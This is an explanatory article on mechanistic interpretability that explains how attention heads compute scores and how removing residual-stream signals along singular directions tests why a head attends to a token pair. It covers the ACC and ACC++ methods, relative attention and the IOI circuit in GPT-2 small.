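# Removing a signal to test why an attention head attends to a token pair

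## What does an attention head compute, and what does it mean to remove a signal?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. At each token, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 across that token and the ones before it, then brings over information from each in proportion to its weight. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, can read off where every head attends in every sentence, but why it attends there is harder to establish.

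A head attends to a token because of what earlier parts of the model wrote into the vectors it compares. One way to test why is to remove some of that content, recompute the attention, and check whether the head still attends to the same token. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduced a method based on this idea, called ACC, which scores the outcome with a linear measure called relative attention. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) followed it with ACC++, which uses the share of attention itself.

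### The residual stream

The usual picture of a transformer's insides comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector at each token position, which they call the residual stream, starts out as the token's embedding, a vector that the model learned for that token. Each layer then contributes through its attention heads and its feed-forward block, a small network that works on one position at a time. Every one of these components computes a vector and adds it to the stream. So at the input to any layer, the residual vector at position $d$ is a plain sum:

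$$x^d = \sum_c o_c^d$$

Here $c$ runs over the upstream components (the embedding, and every head and feed-forward block in earlier layers), and $o_c^d$ is the output of component $c$ at position $d$. The sum is exact, and each component has its own term, so removing a head's output means removing its term from the sum.

GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this work, has 768 numbers in each residual vector and 12 layers of 12 heads. Researchers label its heads by layer and position, both counted from zero, so head 9.9 has 108 heads and nine feed-forward blocks in the layers before it, all adding into the same 768 numbers. Each head works with small, 64-dimensional subspaces of the vector, so different components can use different parts of it without interfering. What a component writes stays in the vector unless a later component writes its negative.

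A normalization step sits between the residual stream and each layer. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their equations because, except for a scaling factor, it can be merged into the neighbouring weights. That factor depends on the vector being normalized, so subtracting a signal from the vector can change it slightly.

### Scores and competition

Call the token that attends the destination and the token it attends to the source. A head multiplies the destination's vector by its query weights $W_Q$ and the source's vector by its key weights $W_K$, and takes the dot product of the results. The two weight matrices always appear together, so it is simpler to multiply them once into the QK matrix, $\Omega = W_Q W_K^\top$. The attention score is then

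$$A'_{ds} = x^{d\top}\,\Omega\,x^s$$

that is, destination vector times QK matrix times source vector. In GPT-2 small $\Omega$ is a 768-by-768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64, so a destination vector can change along at least 704 independent directions without any effect on the score. Some models add bias terms to the queries and keys, and others rotate them according to the token's position. Franco and colleagues prove that both complications can go into the token vectors, provided the weight matrices have full rank, which leaves one fixed $\Omega$ per head and the formula as it stands.

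When the source vector is fixed, the score is linear in the destination vector $x^d$. Since $x^d$ is the sum of upstream outputs, the score again splits exactly into one term per upstream component.

Scores are not yet attention. The head passes them through the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total over all available source tokens:

$$A_{ds} = \frac{e^{A'_{ds}/\sqrt{R}}}{\sum_{j\le d} e^{A'_{dj}/\sqrt{R}}}$$

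$R$ is the head's dimension, 64 in GPT-2 small. The resulting attention weights are positive and sum to one, so one source token can gain weight only if others lose it. If three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0 after the division by $\sqrt{R}$, their weights are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Raising all three scores by 3 leaves these weights unchanged. A component that raises every source token's score equally can therefore contribute a lot to the score of the most heavily weighted token without affecting where the head attends. Conversely, a token can lose most of its weight while its own score stays the same, because another token's score rose.

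A head's attention weights must sum to one even when the head has nothing useful to move. Franco and Crovella (2024) note in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* that heads in that situation normally put their weight on the first token of the text, so high attention to the first token often means only that the head has nothing useful to move.

### Why an attention map cannot say why

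An attention map is the table of these weights for one head and one text. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give an example of how little it explains. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". An earlier analysis by the same group took the attention weights as given and explained the answer as information flowing from the earlier "Sally" token. That is true, but it doesn't explain how the model came to attend to "Sally" rather than some other word.

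When Kamath and colleagues split the attention scores into interactions between features of the two tokens, they found two heuristics in the same heads, one that searches for any name and one that searches for names of aunts and uncles in particular. An attention map shows only one number for each token pair, but in a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", at least two independent matches contributed to the same scores. One paired "Mary" with the token that had followed "Mary", and the other paired aunt-or-uncle names with each other.

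This complaint differs from the better-known one that "attention is not explanation", which concerns whether attention explains the model's output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces that dispute to 2019, when Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could yield the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith found only a weak correlation between attention weights and gradient-based measures of a token's importance. Here the question is why the head attends where it does, and an attention map would not answer it even if the map accounted perfectly for the output. Kadem and Zheng's lesson still applies: a pattern that someone has only observed may accompany a cause without being one.

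Inspecting the vectors directly does not tell us much more. Franco and Crovella (2024) found that in GPT-2 small, the great majority of upstream heads write at least something into the query or key subspace of any given later head, so the presence of a signal there is weak evidence that it influences attention. To test its influence, we need to remove it and see how the attention changes.

### Subtracting a direction

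Let $u$ be a vector of length one. The amount of $x$ that lies along $u$ is the dot product $u^\top x$, and the projection of $x$ onto $u$ is that amount times $u$, or $uu^\top x$. Subtracting the projection from $x$ removes the part along $u$ and leaves the rest of $x$ unchanged.

If $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (2, 1)$, the amount of $x$ along $u$ is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, so the projection is $(1.2, 1.6)$. Subtracting this from $x$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $u$. In GPT-2 small, the same operation would remove one direction and leave the other 767 unchanged.

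ACC and ACC++ usually remove less than this. They subtract what particular upstream components wrote along a direction and leave what the others wrote. Suppose $x$ is the sum of two outputs, $o_1 = (1, 2)$ and $o_2 = (1, -1)$. Along $u$, $o_1$ contributes 2.2 and $o_2$ contributes −0.2. Subtracting only the part from $o_1$, which is $2.2u = (1.32, 1.76)$, gives $(0.68, -0.76)$, which still has the −0.2 along $u$ from $o_2$.

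We can see how this affects attention in a hypothetical one-dimensional head, whose score is the destination's component along $u$ times the source's component along a matching key-side direction. In this example, three source tokens have components of 2, 1 and 0 along that key-side direction.

| Destination vector | Amount along $u$ | Scores | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% |
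| Part written by $o_1$ removed | −0.2 | −0.4, −0.2, 0 | 26.9%, 32.9%, 40.2% |
| Everything along $u$ removed | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% |

Without the contribution of $o_1$, the first token goes from receiving by far the most attention to receiving the least. Removing more of the vector does not necessarily lower that attention further. In the bottom row, it restores some of the attention, because $o_2$ had been reducing it.

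A real head in GPT-2 small has up to 64 such pairs of directions, which we can extract from $\Omega$ using the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorization. A signal is the part of the upstream components' output that lies in the directions the head uses to attend to a given pair of tokens. To remove a signal, we subtract it from the residual vector and recompute what depends on that vector.

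### Setting a value and observing one

Searching a large body of text for places where the residual vector already has only a small component along $u$ is easier than removing that component, but it doesn't isolate the component's effect. Those texts would also differ from the original in their words, their grammar, and the tokens competing for attention. If the head attends elsewhere in them, any of these differences could be responsible.

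The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation to distinguish the two experiments. As Pearl and Bareinboim define it in *External Validity* (2015), $\mathrm{do}(x)$ replaces the function that normally produces $X$ with a constant and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The stained fingers example in *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* shows why the notation is needed. Stained fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, so the probability of cancer given stains, $P(Y \mid X = x)$, varies with $x$. Scrubbing the fingers clean doesn't change anyone's risk, so $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X = x))$ is the same for every $x$.

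A transformer suits this definition unusually well. An epidemiologist has to estimate what would have happened; here every function is on the computer. For a fixed text the forward pass is deterministic, and *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) describes an intervention in a deterministic causal model in just these terms, as replacing selected equations by assigned values. The assigned value in this test is the old vector minus the signal $\Delta$:

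$$\mathrm{do}\left(x^d \leftarrow x^d - \Delta\right)$$

Franco and colleagues define two versions of the removal. The destination version changes the vector only where it serves as the query. Since a token can attend to itself, the same vector also serves as one of the keys, and that copy keeps its old value. The source version leaves the query unchanged and subtracts from the keys what the chosen components wrote along the chosen directions. It does this at every available source position, including those that compete with the tested token for attention. Both versions recompute only this head's attention, not the rest of the network.

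Removing a signal tests whether the head would still attend to this pair of tokens if certain upstream components had not written into this subspace. In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a conference poster about ACC, Franco and Crovella look for the smallest set of components and the smallest subspace for which the head would not.

### The IOI task and its heads

Most of the worked examples in this literature use one small language task, called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads that together find the names, discard the one that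 occurs twice, and output the other.

| Role | Main heads | Attends from | Attends to | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | which token came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | much the same, by way of the previous-token heads |
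| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | a signal that steers name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | the name it attends to, as the prediction |

Some of these roles also appear in models other than GPT-2. Many language models have previous-token heads, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that removing a single subcomponent of another model's attention weights destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them heavily. That experiment edits the weights, so it affects how the model processes every text, whereas removing a signal leaves the weights unchanged and applies to one pair of tokens in one sentence.

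The S-inhibition heads best illustrate a signal. Wang and colleagues found that the heads' output contains two kinds of information, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. When they scrambled each separately, position mattered more than twice as much. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) narrowed the signal down further, to one-dimensional components of the inhibition heads' output that control which name the mover head avoids.

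When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers in GPT-2 small at once, the model's margin in favour of the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over.

Name mover 9.9 attends from the final "to" back to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads have written into the vector at "to", which supplies the query. When Wang and colleagues replaced that contribution to the name movers' queries with one from a sentence about three unrelated people, attention to the first "John" rose and attention to "Mary" fell. The signal lowers John's score, which can keep the head attending to "Mary" without adding anything to Mary's own score. A test that measured only Mary's score would miss this effect.

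## Which directions are candidates for the signal?

Subtracting a signal from the vector at the final "to" requires first choosing some directions. The rank of the QK matrix limits the choice to a 64-dimensional subspace, but this still contains infinitely many directions and infinitely many possible sets of 64 perpendicular axes. ACC and ACC++ use the axes from the singular value decomposition of the QK matrix.

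### One term per singular direction

The decomposition writes the QK matrix of a head with dimension $R$ as a sum of $R$ simple matrices:

$$\Omega = \sum_{k=1}^{R} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The query-side directions $u_k$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the key-side directions $v_k$. The singular values $\sigma_k$ are non-negative numbers, listed from largest to smallest. Putting this sum into the formula for the attention score gives

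$$A'_{ds} = \sum_{k=1}^{R} \sigma_k \left(u_k^\top x^d\right)\left(v_k^\top x^s\right)$$

In GPT-2 small the score is therefore a sum of 64 terms. Each term is the product of $\sigma_k$, the destination vector's component along $u_k$, and the source vector's component along $v_k$. There are no cross terms, so the destination's component along $u_3$ interacts only with the source's component along $v_3$.

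Which directions matter depends on the two tokens, so we can't identify them from the weights alone. A direction with a large singular value can still contribute a small term. For example, a head might have two singular directions, with singular values 5 and 1. If the destination vector has amounts 0.2 and 3 along them and the source vector has 0.5 and 4, the terms are 0.5 and 12. The direction with the smaller singular value then supplies 96% of the score.

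These axes also let us remove one term without changing the others. If we subtract from the destination vector its projection onto $u_3$, the third term becomes zero for every source token and the other 63 terms don't change. The same holds on the key side for $v_3$. Many sets of perpendicular axes have this property on one side, but only the singular directions have it on both (when two singular values are equal, their directions are not unique).

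Flipping the signs of $u_k$ and $v_k$ together changes nothing, so Franco and Crovella pick the sign that makes the destination's amount positive. They absorb GPT-2's query and key biases by appending a constant 1 to every vector, and drop the extra entry after projecting.

### The sparse decomposition hypothesis

In 2024, Franco and Crovella proposed the sparse decomposition hypothesis, an empirical claim that a few of the 64 terms often dominate. The algebra doesn't require this. Under the hypothesis, if a head's task is to detect something that occupies a low-dimensional part of each of two tokens, a distinct subset of the terms will be large when both tokens contain it.

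The motivation is a lemma showing that, among all rank-one matrices of a fixed size, a rescaled $xy^\top$ gives the highest score to a pair of vectors $x$ and $y$. Training that rewards a head for matching $x$ with $y$ would therefore tend to turn some $u_k$ towards $x$ and the corresponding $v_k$ towards $y$.

The noise is the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. The remaining terms count as large and make up the signal. Suppose a score of 14 is the sum of eight terms: 9, 6, 2, 1, 0.5, −1, −1.5 and −2. The last six add up to −1, and including the 6 would push their sum above zero. The signal is therefore 9 and 6, and their sum of 15 is close to the full score.

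They applied the rule to GPT-2 small on 256 IOI prompts, looking only at cases where a head put more than half of its attention weight on one source token other than the first token of the text. The signal usually took up 20 or fewer of the 64 directions, and often 2 or 3. To check whether this result was specific to IOI sentences, they repeated the count on the first 21 tokens of 256 texts from The Pile, a large general collection, and again found that the signal took up few directions.

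The heads differed in ways that fit their known roles. The previous-token head 4.11 mainly used one direction, and the S-inhibition head 8.6 used about six, which stayed much the same across prompts. Name mover 9.9 used more, and 12 of its directions recurred in at least 100 cases. Franco and Crovella measured how much of each token's vector lay in the 12 key-side directions, and this amount cleanly separated the names in the prompts from the other words.

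The duplicate-token head 3.0 is the exception. Its signal is spread over a broad set of directions, so a search for a small signal would find little in a head like this. This makes sense because the head has to detect that two tokens are identical, which requires comparing them along every dimension it can.

Restricting attention to the signal directions also makes it much easier to see which upstream heads matter. When Franco and Crovella scored every upstream head's contribution to name mover 9.9 along all 64 directions, many heads scored highly, and the ones that Wang and colleagues had identified did not stand out. When they used only the signal directions, most of the middle-layer heads no longer scored highly. The S-inhibition head 8.6 was then prominent, and 7.3 and 7.9 were also visible. ACC++ later scored pairs of components and directions together.

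Franco and Crovella call the rule perhaps too permissive, since it may admit directions that don't matter. It also discards every negative term, although they saw that a few strongly negative terms help to determine when a head does *not* attend. And it can make a spread-out score look sparse. If the eight terms were 5, 4, 3, 2, −2, −3, −4 and −4.5, the score would be 0.5, and the rule would keep only the 5 as signal, even though all eight terms contributed about equally. A low count of signal directions is good evidence of sparsity only when the score is large compared with the individual terms.

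### Why singular directions might match features

Even if the score is truly sparse, the singular directions may not correspond to anything the model represents. In this literature, a feature is a direction or low-dimensional subspace that has a consistent meaning and some use in the model. There is no obvious reason for a singular direction to match a feature. Singular directions are perpendicular to each other, so several features could match them at once only if those features were also nearly perpendicular.

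Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied the question in a toy model whose features they could observe directly. They started from a small autoencoder that Elhage and others introduced in 2022, which stores many features in fewer dimensions. Each token is a sum of features with random strengths, and the network learns feature directions that let it recover those strengths from the sum. They added one attention head, specified which pairs of features should attract attention and by how much, and then trained the feature directions and the head's QK matrix together.

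Without the head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed ten pairs of opposites, spread evenly over the space. The researchers then trained a head to attend whenever feature 0 was in the destination token and feature 1 was in the source token. The trained QK matrix had a single large singular value. Its query-side direction lined up with feature 0 and its key-side direction with feature 1. Those two features had also become perpendicular to all the others, which now occupied the remaining eight dimensions.

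The effect also held at a larger scale, with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of interest. All 40 features aligned with singular directions, and the singular values followed the order of importance the researchers set. In a smaller run with four pairs, the alignments came one at a time, starting with the most important pair. The first query-side direction reached its final position at around step 1,500 of 10,000. The second kept moving until about step 4,000, and then the next feature in line also shifted abruptly. Alignment persisted across changes in the number of features, the head dimension, the context length, the random seed and the weight given to attention in training. It failed when features appeared in fewer than about 4% of tokens, because the relevant pairs occurred too rarely for the head to learn them.

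### What the theorems prove

The theory covers simpler cases than the simulations. Let the columns of $X$ be the unit-length features that can occur in destination tokens, and the columns of $Y$ those that can occur in source tokens. Each token is the sum of a random subset of its features. The features stay fixed while the head is trained to attend when $x_1$ is in the destination and $y_1$ is in the source. The matrices $\Sigma_X = XX^\top$ and $\Sigma_Y = YY^\top$ measure how crowded the features are in each direction.

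Franco and colleagues express this aim as a "teacher" head whose attention the trained head must reproduce:

$$\Omega_T = \alpha\left(\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1\right)\left(\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1\right)^\top$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive scale. The inverse matrices correct for overlap, so that the teacher responds to $x_1$ itself and less to features that resemble it. Theorem 1 states that the training loss has exactly one minimum, at $\Omega = \Omega_T$. The loss is lowest only when both heads produce the same attention weights. Equal weights mean that the scores differ at most by a constant, and this constant cancels when one compares two source tokens. Since the random tokens vary in every direction, the two matrices must then be equal.

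The trained matrix therefore has rank one, and its singular directions are proportional to $\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1$ and $\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1$. If the features are isotropic, meaning equally spread in all directions, both $\Sigma$ matrices are multiples of the identity and the singular directions point exactly along $x_1$ and $y_1$ (Corollary 1). However, much of this result comes from the choice of teacher. The theorem shows that training recovers the teacher's directions, which are close to the features because the researchers built the teacher that way. The construction is sensible, since it is the least-squares solution for scoring this pair 1 and all others 0, but a head in a language model has no such teacher.

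Theorem 2 relaxes isotropy. It writes $\Sigma_X = \frac{N}{D}(I + E_X)$ for $N$ features in $D$ dimensions, and likewise for $Y$, so that the size of $E_X$ measures the departure from an even spread. When $\|E_X\|$ and $\|E_Y\|$ are both below 1/2 and

$$\tau = 4\|E_X\|\|E_Y\| + 2\|E_X\| + 2\|E_Y\|$$

is below 1, the sine of the angle between each singular direction and its feature is less than $\tau/(1-\tau)$. If both norms are 0.05, $\tau$ is 0.21 and the angle is at most about 15 degrees. Once both exceed about 0.11, the bound passes 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

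Real models are far outside that range. Franco and colleagues used the entries of learned feature dictionaries as stand-ins for GPT-2's features and measured $\|E_X\|$ between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. They then distorted the features of their toy model by similar amounts, froze them, and trained only the head. Even near the top of the measured range, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its best-matching singular direction stayed above 0.75. They consider this good alignment, but it corresponds to an angle of up to about 41 degrees, and a random vector in ten dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the best-matching of ten perpendicular directions. The bound is clearly too pessimistic, but alignment under strong distortion is also much looser than in the isotropic case. Multiplying the singular directions by $\Sigma_X$, as Theorem 1 suggests, improved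 the match considerably. In a real model, that correction requires an estimate of the features.

Theorem 3 instead fixes the QK matrix and lets the features move. It assumes that one pair is already aligned and that training penalizes overlap between features. The key-side feature of the other pair then ends up perpendicular to the aligned one, provided some perpendicular placement fits the target attention equally well. None of the theorems covers features and weights that train together, as they do in a language model, so the evidence for that case comes from the simulations.

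### Sparsity in a real model, and the rotation control

Nobody has an independent list of a real model's features, so nobody can directly measure whether singular directions align with them. If they do align, and a head attends to a pair of tokens because of a few features, then only a few singular directions should contribute much. Franco and colleagues tested this prediction. They measured contributions to relative attention, which is the score of the chosen token minus the average score of the others, because a head attends to a token only if its score is high compared with the others.

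The prediction held in the toy model. Late in training, a token pair with one feature pair of interest had one significant term, and the terms were larger when the features were stronger. Token pairs without any feature of interest had no sparse pattern.

For a language model they used Pythia-160M, which comes with saved copies from throughout its training. They gave it one IOI prompt and examined 12 heads that earlier work had assigned to the task, each at the token pair associated with its role. For the terms $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of a head's relative attention, they computed

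$$S(v) = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |v_i|\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i^2}$$

This equals 1 when all terms have the same magnitude and $1/n$ when only one is nonzero. Unlike the signal-and-noise rule, it doesn't depend on whether the terms cancel. $S$, averaged over the 12 heads, fell during training, much as it had in the toy model. By the end, one to four directions were typically enough to account for a head's relative attention, though some heads were much less sparse than others.

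Franco and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the singular values alone explain this result. If a QK matrix had a few large singular values and many tiny ones, a few terms would dominate whatever the tokens contained. To test this, they randomly rotated the singular directions while keeping the singular values the same, and the fall in $S$ disappeared. In the real matrices, some of the largest terms also belonged to the smallest singular values.

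The control shows that the trained directions have a special relation to the token vectors, but not that they align with features. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular directions may instead follow "cone directions", which are over-represented among a model's features. One prompt is also a small sample. Franco and colleagues average their GPT-2 counts over 128 IOI prompts, and the counts are small for most heads. But they apply the same rule as in 2024 to relative attention, so the counts have the same weakness when positive and negative terms cancel.

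Pythia rotates its queries and keys by position, so its effective QK matrix changes with the distance between the tokens, while GPT-2 uses the same matrix at every distance. Both models showed sparsity. In a toy model with rotation, features still aligned with the singular directions of the matrix for distance zero, including one pair of features whose target score varied with distance.

The cleanest results come from heads with at least as many dimensions as feature pairs to detect. Franco and colleagues also tried a head with five dimensions and up to ten pairs. The less important pairs shared the singular direction with the smallest singular value, while most of the other directions still matched one feature each. The head could not distinguish the pairs that shared a direction, and could respond to the query side of one together with the key side of another. Removing that direction would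 remove several features, so the removal test could show that the head needed something along it, but not which feature.

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) also used singular directions, but selected them by their effect on the model's output, so their result doesn't rest on any rule about the size of score terms. They decomposed the QK matrices of a model's heads, along with the matrices that write head outputs and those of the feed-forward blocks. They gave every singular direction a mask value between 0 and 1 and trained the masks to preserve the model's predictions while switching off as many directions as possible. A mask of zero on a QK direction deletes its term from the score of every token pair. Sparse masks closely reproduced the model's behaviour on IOI and two other tasks, and heads known as name movers contained several overlapping subfunctions along different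 directions.

### Learned features as candidates

Singular directions come without labels, and a researcher who finds that a head relies on direction 37 still has to work out what direction 37 represents. Sparse autoencoders offer an alternative. These are networks trained to rewrite each residual vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, many of which researchers can describe in words. If $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i$ its strength at a token, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) sets out:

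$$A'_{ds} = \sum_i \sum_j z_i^d\, z_j^s\; f_i^\top \Omega f_j + \text{bias terms}$$

Kamath and colleagues used this kind of expansion on Claude 3.5 Haiku, adding terms for the part of each vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Their results are far easier to read than a list of numbered directions. They also ran a removal experiment with dictionary features as the signal. In the "Aunt Sally" sentence, they scaled down the features for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally", only where the vector served as a key and in the 3–10% of heads most involved. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

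Getting labeled features requires training an autoencoder first, and the explanation can lie in the error terms, the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In a multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues could see that heads responded to a "correct answer" feature, but they could not trace in detail how the model had computed it because of the error terms. An autoencoder also gives far more terms than the singular value decomposition, which always gives 64 that add up exactly. A dictionary for GPT-2 small with 24,576 entries has about 600 million possible pairs per head, although only features active in the two tokens contribute.

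Dictionary features are also harder to remove in isolation. There are too many of them to all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions, so subtracting the projection onto one feature also removes part of every feature that overlaps with it. Subtracting only that feature's contribution, $z_i f_i$, avoids this, but the result then depends on how the autoencoder happened to divide the vector. The two kinds of direction can complement each other. HeadVis, a tool for studying attention heads described on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, offers both low-rank projections and attributions to dictionary features.

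A researcher who already has a feature in mind can look for its directions. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect many queries, each with one key that matches it on the chosen feature and one that doesn't. They average the products of queries and keys separately for the matching and non-matching pairs, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is the interaction due to the match, and its singular value decomposition gives the feature's directions for both queries and keys.

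In a toy head with known features, the method recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the features together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. Swapping two keys' components in the recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one token to the other, while swaps in random subspaces of the same size moved much less. When the features needed more dimensions than the head had, they overlapped and the method recovered the wrong number. Lee and colleagues point out that the researcher defines the feature by choosing the matching and non-matching keys. Even when the head had enough dimensions, it split their multi-dimensional features into independent components, so it didn't use the features as they had defined them.

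## When does removing a signal turn relative attention negative?

The singular directions give ACC a list of candidates, but the method also needs a rule for when the head no longer counts as attending. ACC uses the uniform share as its reference point. If a destination token has $d$ available source tokens, including itself, a head that attends to them equally gives each a weight of $1/d$. A weight of zero can't be the reference point because softmax turns every score into a positive number. In their work on singular directions, Franco and colleagues write that no strict threshold defines "attending", but that the weight should at least exceed the uniform share.

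Whether a weight exceeds $1/d$ depends on every score in the row, so it is hard to tell how much each of the 64 directions and hundred or more upstream components contributes. Franco and Crovella call this nonlinearity a main difficulty, so they replace the attention weight with a linear quantity whose sign still gives some information about the weight.

### The chosen token against the average of the others

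That quantity is relative attention, the score of the chosen source token minus the average score of all the other available source tokens:

$$r_{ds} = A'_{ds} - \frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{j\le d,\; j\neq s} A'_{dj}$$

Relative attention is undefined for the first token of a text, because that token can attend only to itself. The examples below use scores divided by $\sqrt{R}$, as in the softmax function. In GPT-2 small, this division makes relative attention eight times smaller but doesn't change its sign.

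Subtracting the average is necessary because a raw score of zero has no special meaning. If four source tokens have scores of −5, −5, 0 and −5, the third gets 98% of the attention. If all four have a score of 10, the third gets 25%. Its relative attention is 5 in the first case and 0 in the second. A component that raises every source token's score equally doesn't change relative attention.

The formula also has a close connection to softmax itself. When all the scores are equal, each weight is $1/d$, and small departures from equality change the chosen token's weight almost linearly:

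$$A_{ds} \approx \frac{1}{d} + \frac{d-1}{d^2}\, r_{ds}$$

Up to constants, then, relative attention is the linear approximation to the attention weight around uniform attention. It should be accurate when a head's scores differ only slightly and inaccurate when a few scores are far above the rest, as they usually are in the heads that researchers want to explain.

### Why a negative value means low attention

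Franco and Crovella state that relative attention is linear and that it is positive whenever the attention weight is above $1/d$. Equivalently, and more usefully, the attention weight is at most $1/d$ whenever relative attention is zero or negative.

This follows from Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, one whose graph curves upwards, the average of the function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. The exponential function is convex. Write $a_j$ for the scaled scores and $m$ for the average of the scaled scores of all source tokens except $s$. Then

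$$\frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{j\neq s} e^{a_j} \;\ge\; e^{m}$$

The sum on the left, without the factor in front, is the part of the softmax denominator that belongs to the competing tokens. Replacing it with the smaller quantity $(d-1)e^m$ can only make the fraction larger:

$$A_{ds} = \frac{e^{a_s}}{e^{a_s} + \sum_{j\neq s} e^{a_j}} \;\le\; \frac{e^{a_s}}{e^{a_s} + (d-1)e^{m}} = \frac{1}{1 + (d-1)e^{-r}}$$

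where $r = a_s - m$ is the scaled relative attention. If $r$ is zero or negative, $e^{-r}$ is at least 1, the last denominator is at least $d$, and the weight is at most $1/d$.

The inequality also holds for positive values, so relative attention always sets a maximum for the weight. With four source tokens, the weight is at most 48% when relative attention is 1 and at most 11% when it is −1. A token reaches its maximum weight when all its competitors have the same score.

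The ceiling also implies a minimum relative attention for a strongly attended token. A token with half of the attention has a relative attention of at least $\ln(d-1)$, which is 1.1 with four source tokens, 2.9 with 20 and 6.9 with 1,000. Removing a signal makes this token's relative attention negative only if it lowers it by more than that minimum.

### How much a removal takes away

Let $\bar{x}$ be the average of the other source tokens' residual vectors. Because the score is linear in the source vector, the average of the scores is the score of the average, and

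$$r_{ds} = x^{d\top}\,\Omega\,(x^s - \bar{x})$$

Relative attention is therefore an ordinary attention score, with the source vector replaced by its difference from the average competitor. It splits over the singular directions in the same way:

$$r_{ds} = \sum_{k=1}^{R} \sigma_k \left(u_k^\top x^d\right)\, v_k^\top (x^s - \bar{x})$$

If we subtract a signal $\Delta$ from the destination vector, relative attention becomes

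$$r_{ds} - \Delta^\top \Omega\,(x^s - \bar{x})$$

The second term is the signal's contribution. Removing the signal lowers relative attention by exactly this amount, whatever else the vector contains. The result is negative if and only if the contribution is larger than the original relative attention.

Removing a signal turns relative attention negative when the signal contributed more than the total relative attention. This can happen only if something that remains in the destination vector favours the competing tokens over the chosen one. If nothing does, removing helpful signals can lower relative attention no further than zero. In the one-dimensional example at the start, the output of $o_2$ favoured the competitors.

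The same rule holds on the source side if we account for the other source tokens. Subtracting $\Delta^j$ from each source vector $x^j$ lowers relative attention by $x^{d\top}\Omega$ times the difference between $\Delta^s$ and the average of the other $\Delta^j$. Suppose one component's output adds 2, 2, 3 and 2 to the scores of four source tokens, and we have chosen the third. Removing that output from all four lowers the chosen token's score by 3 but relative attention by only 1. Removing it from the chosen token alone would lower relative attention by the full 3, even though the component also added 2 of those 3 points to every other token.

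The subtraction is exact only when the signal is removed from one side at a time. Suppose a head has a single direction, and the amount along it is 2 at the destination and 3 at the source, for a score of 6. Lowering the destination's amount by 1 reduces the score by 3, and lowering the source's amount by 1 reduces it by 2. Doing both leaves $1 \times 2 = 2$, a loss of 4 instead of 5, because the two removals overlap.

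In real models, removing a signal also changes the scaling factor in the normalization step. For a destination removal, recomputing the factor multiplies everything that remains of the destination vector by one positive number. Apart from the effect of the bias terms, this can't change the sign of relative attention. For a source removal, each token has its own factor, so relative attention very close to zero could change sign.

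The other complication is rotation. According to *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026), a version of the ACC++ paper, ACC used a separate QK matrix for each position in models that rotate their queries and keys. The chosen token and its competitors then have different matrices. Every score is still linear in the destination vector, so the contributions still add up, but a query-side direction is no longer paired with the same key-side direction for every source token. ACC++ removes this difficulty by using a single matrix per head, so each head needs only one singular value decomposition.

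### How ACC chooses what to remove

ACC selects the signal in two steps. It first finds the smallest set of singular directions whose contributions add up to the total relative attention, and these directions span the causal subspace. ACC then divides the relative attention within that subspace among the upstream components, and again takes the smallest set whose contributions add up to the total. The contributions will rarely match the total exactly, so "add up to" has to mean "reach or exceed".

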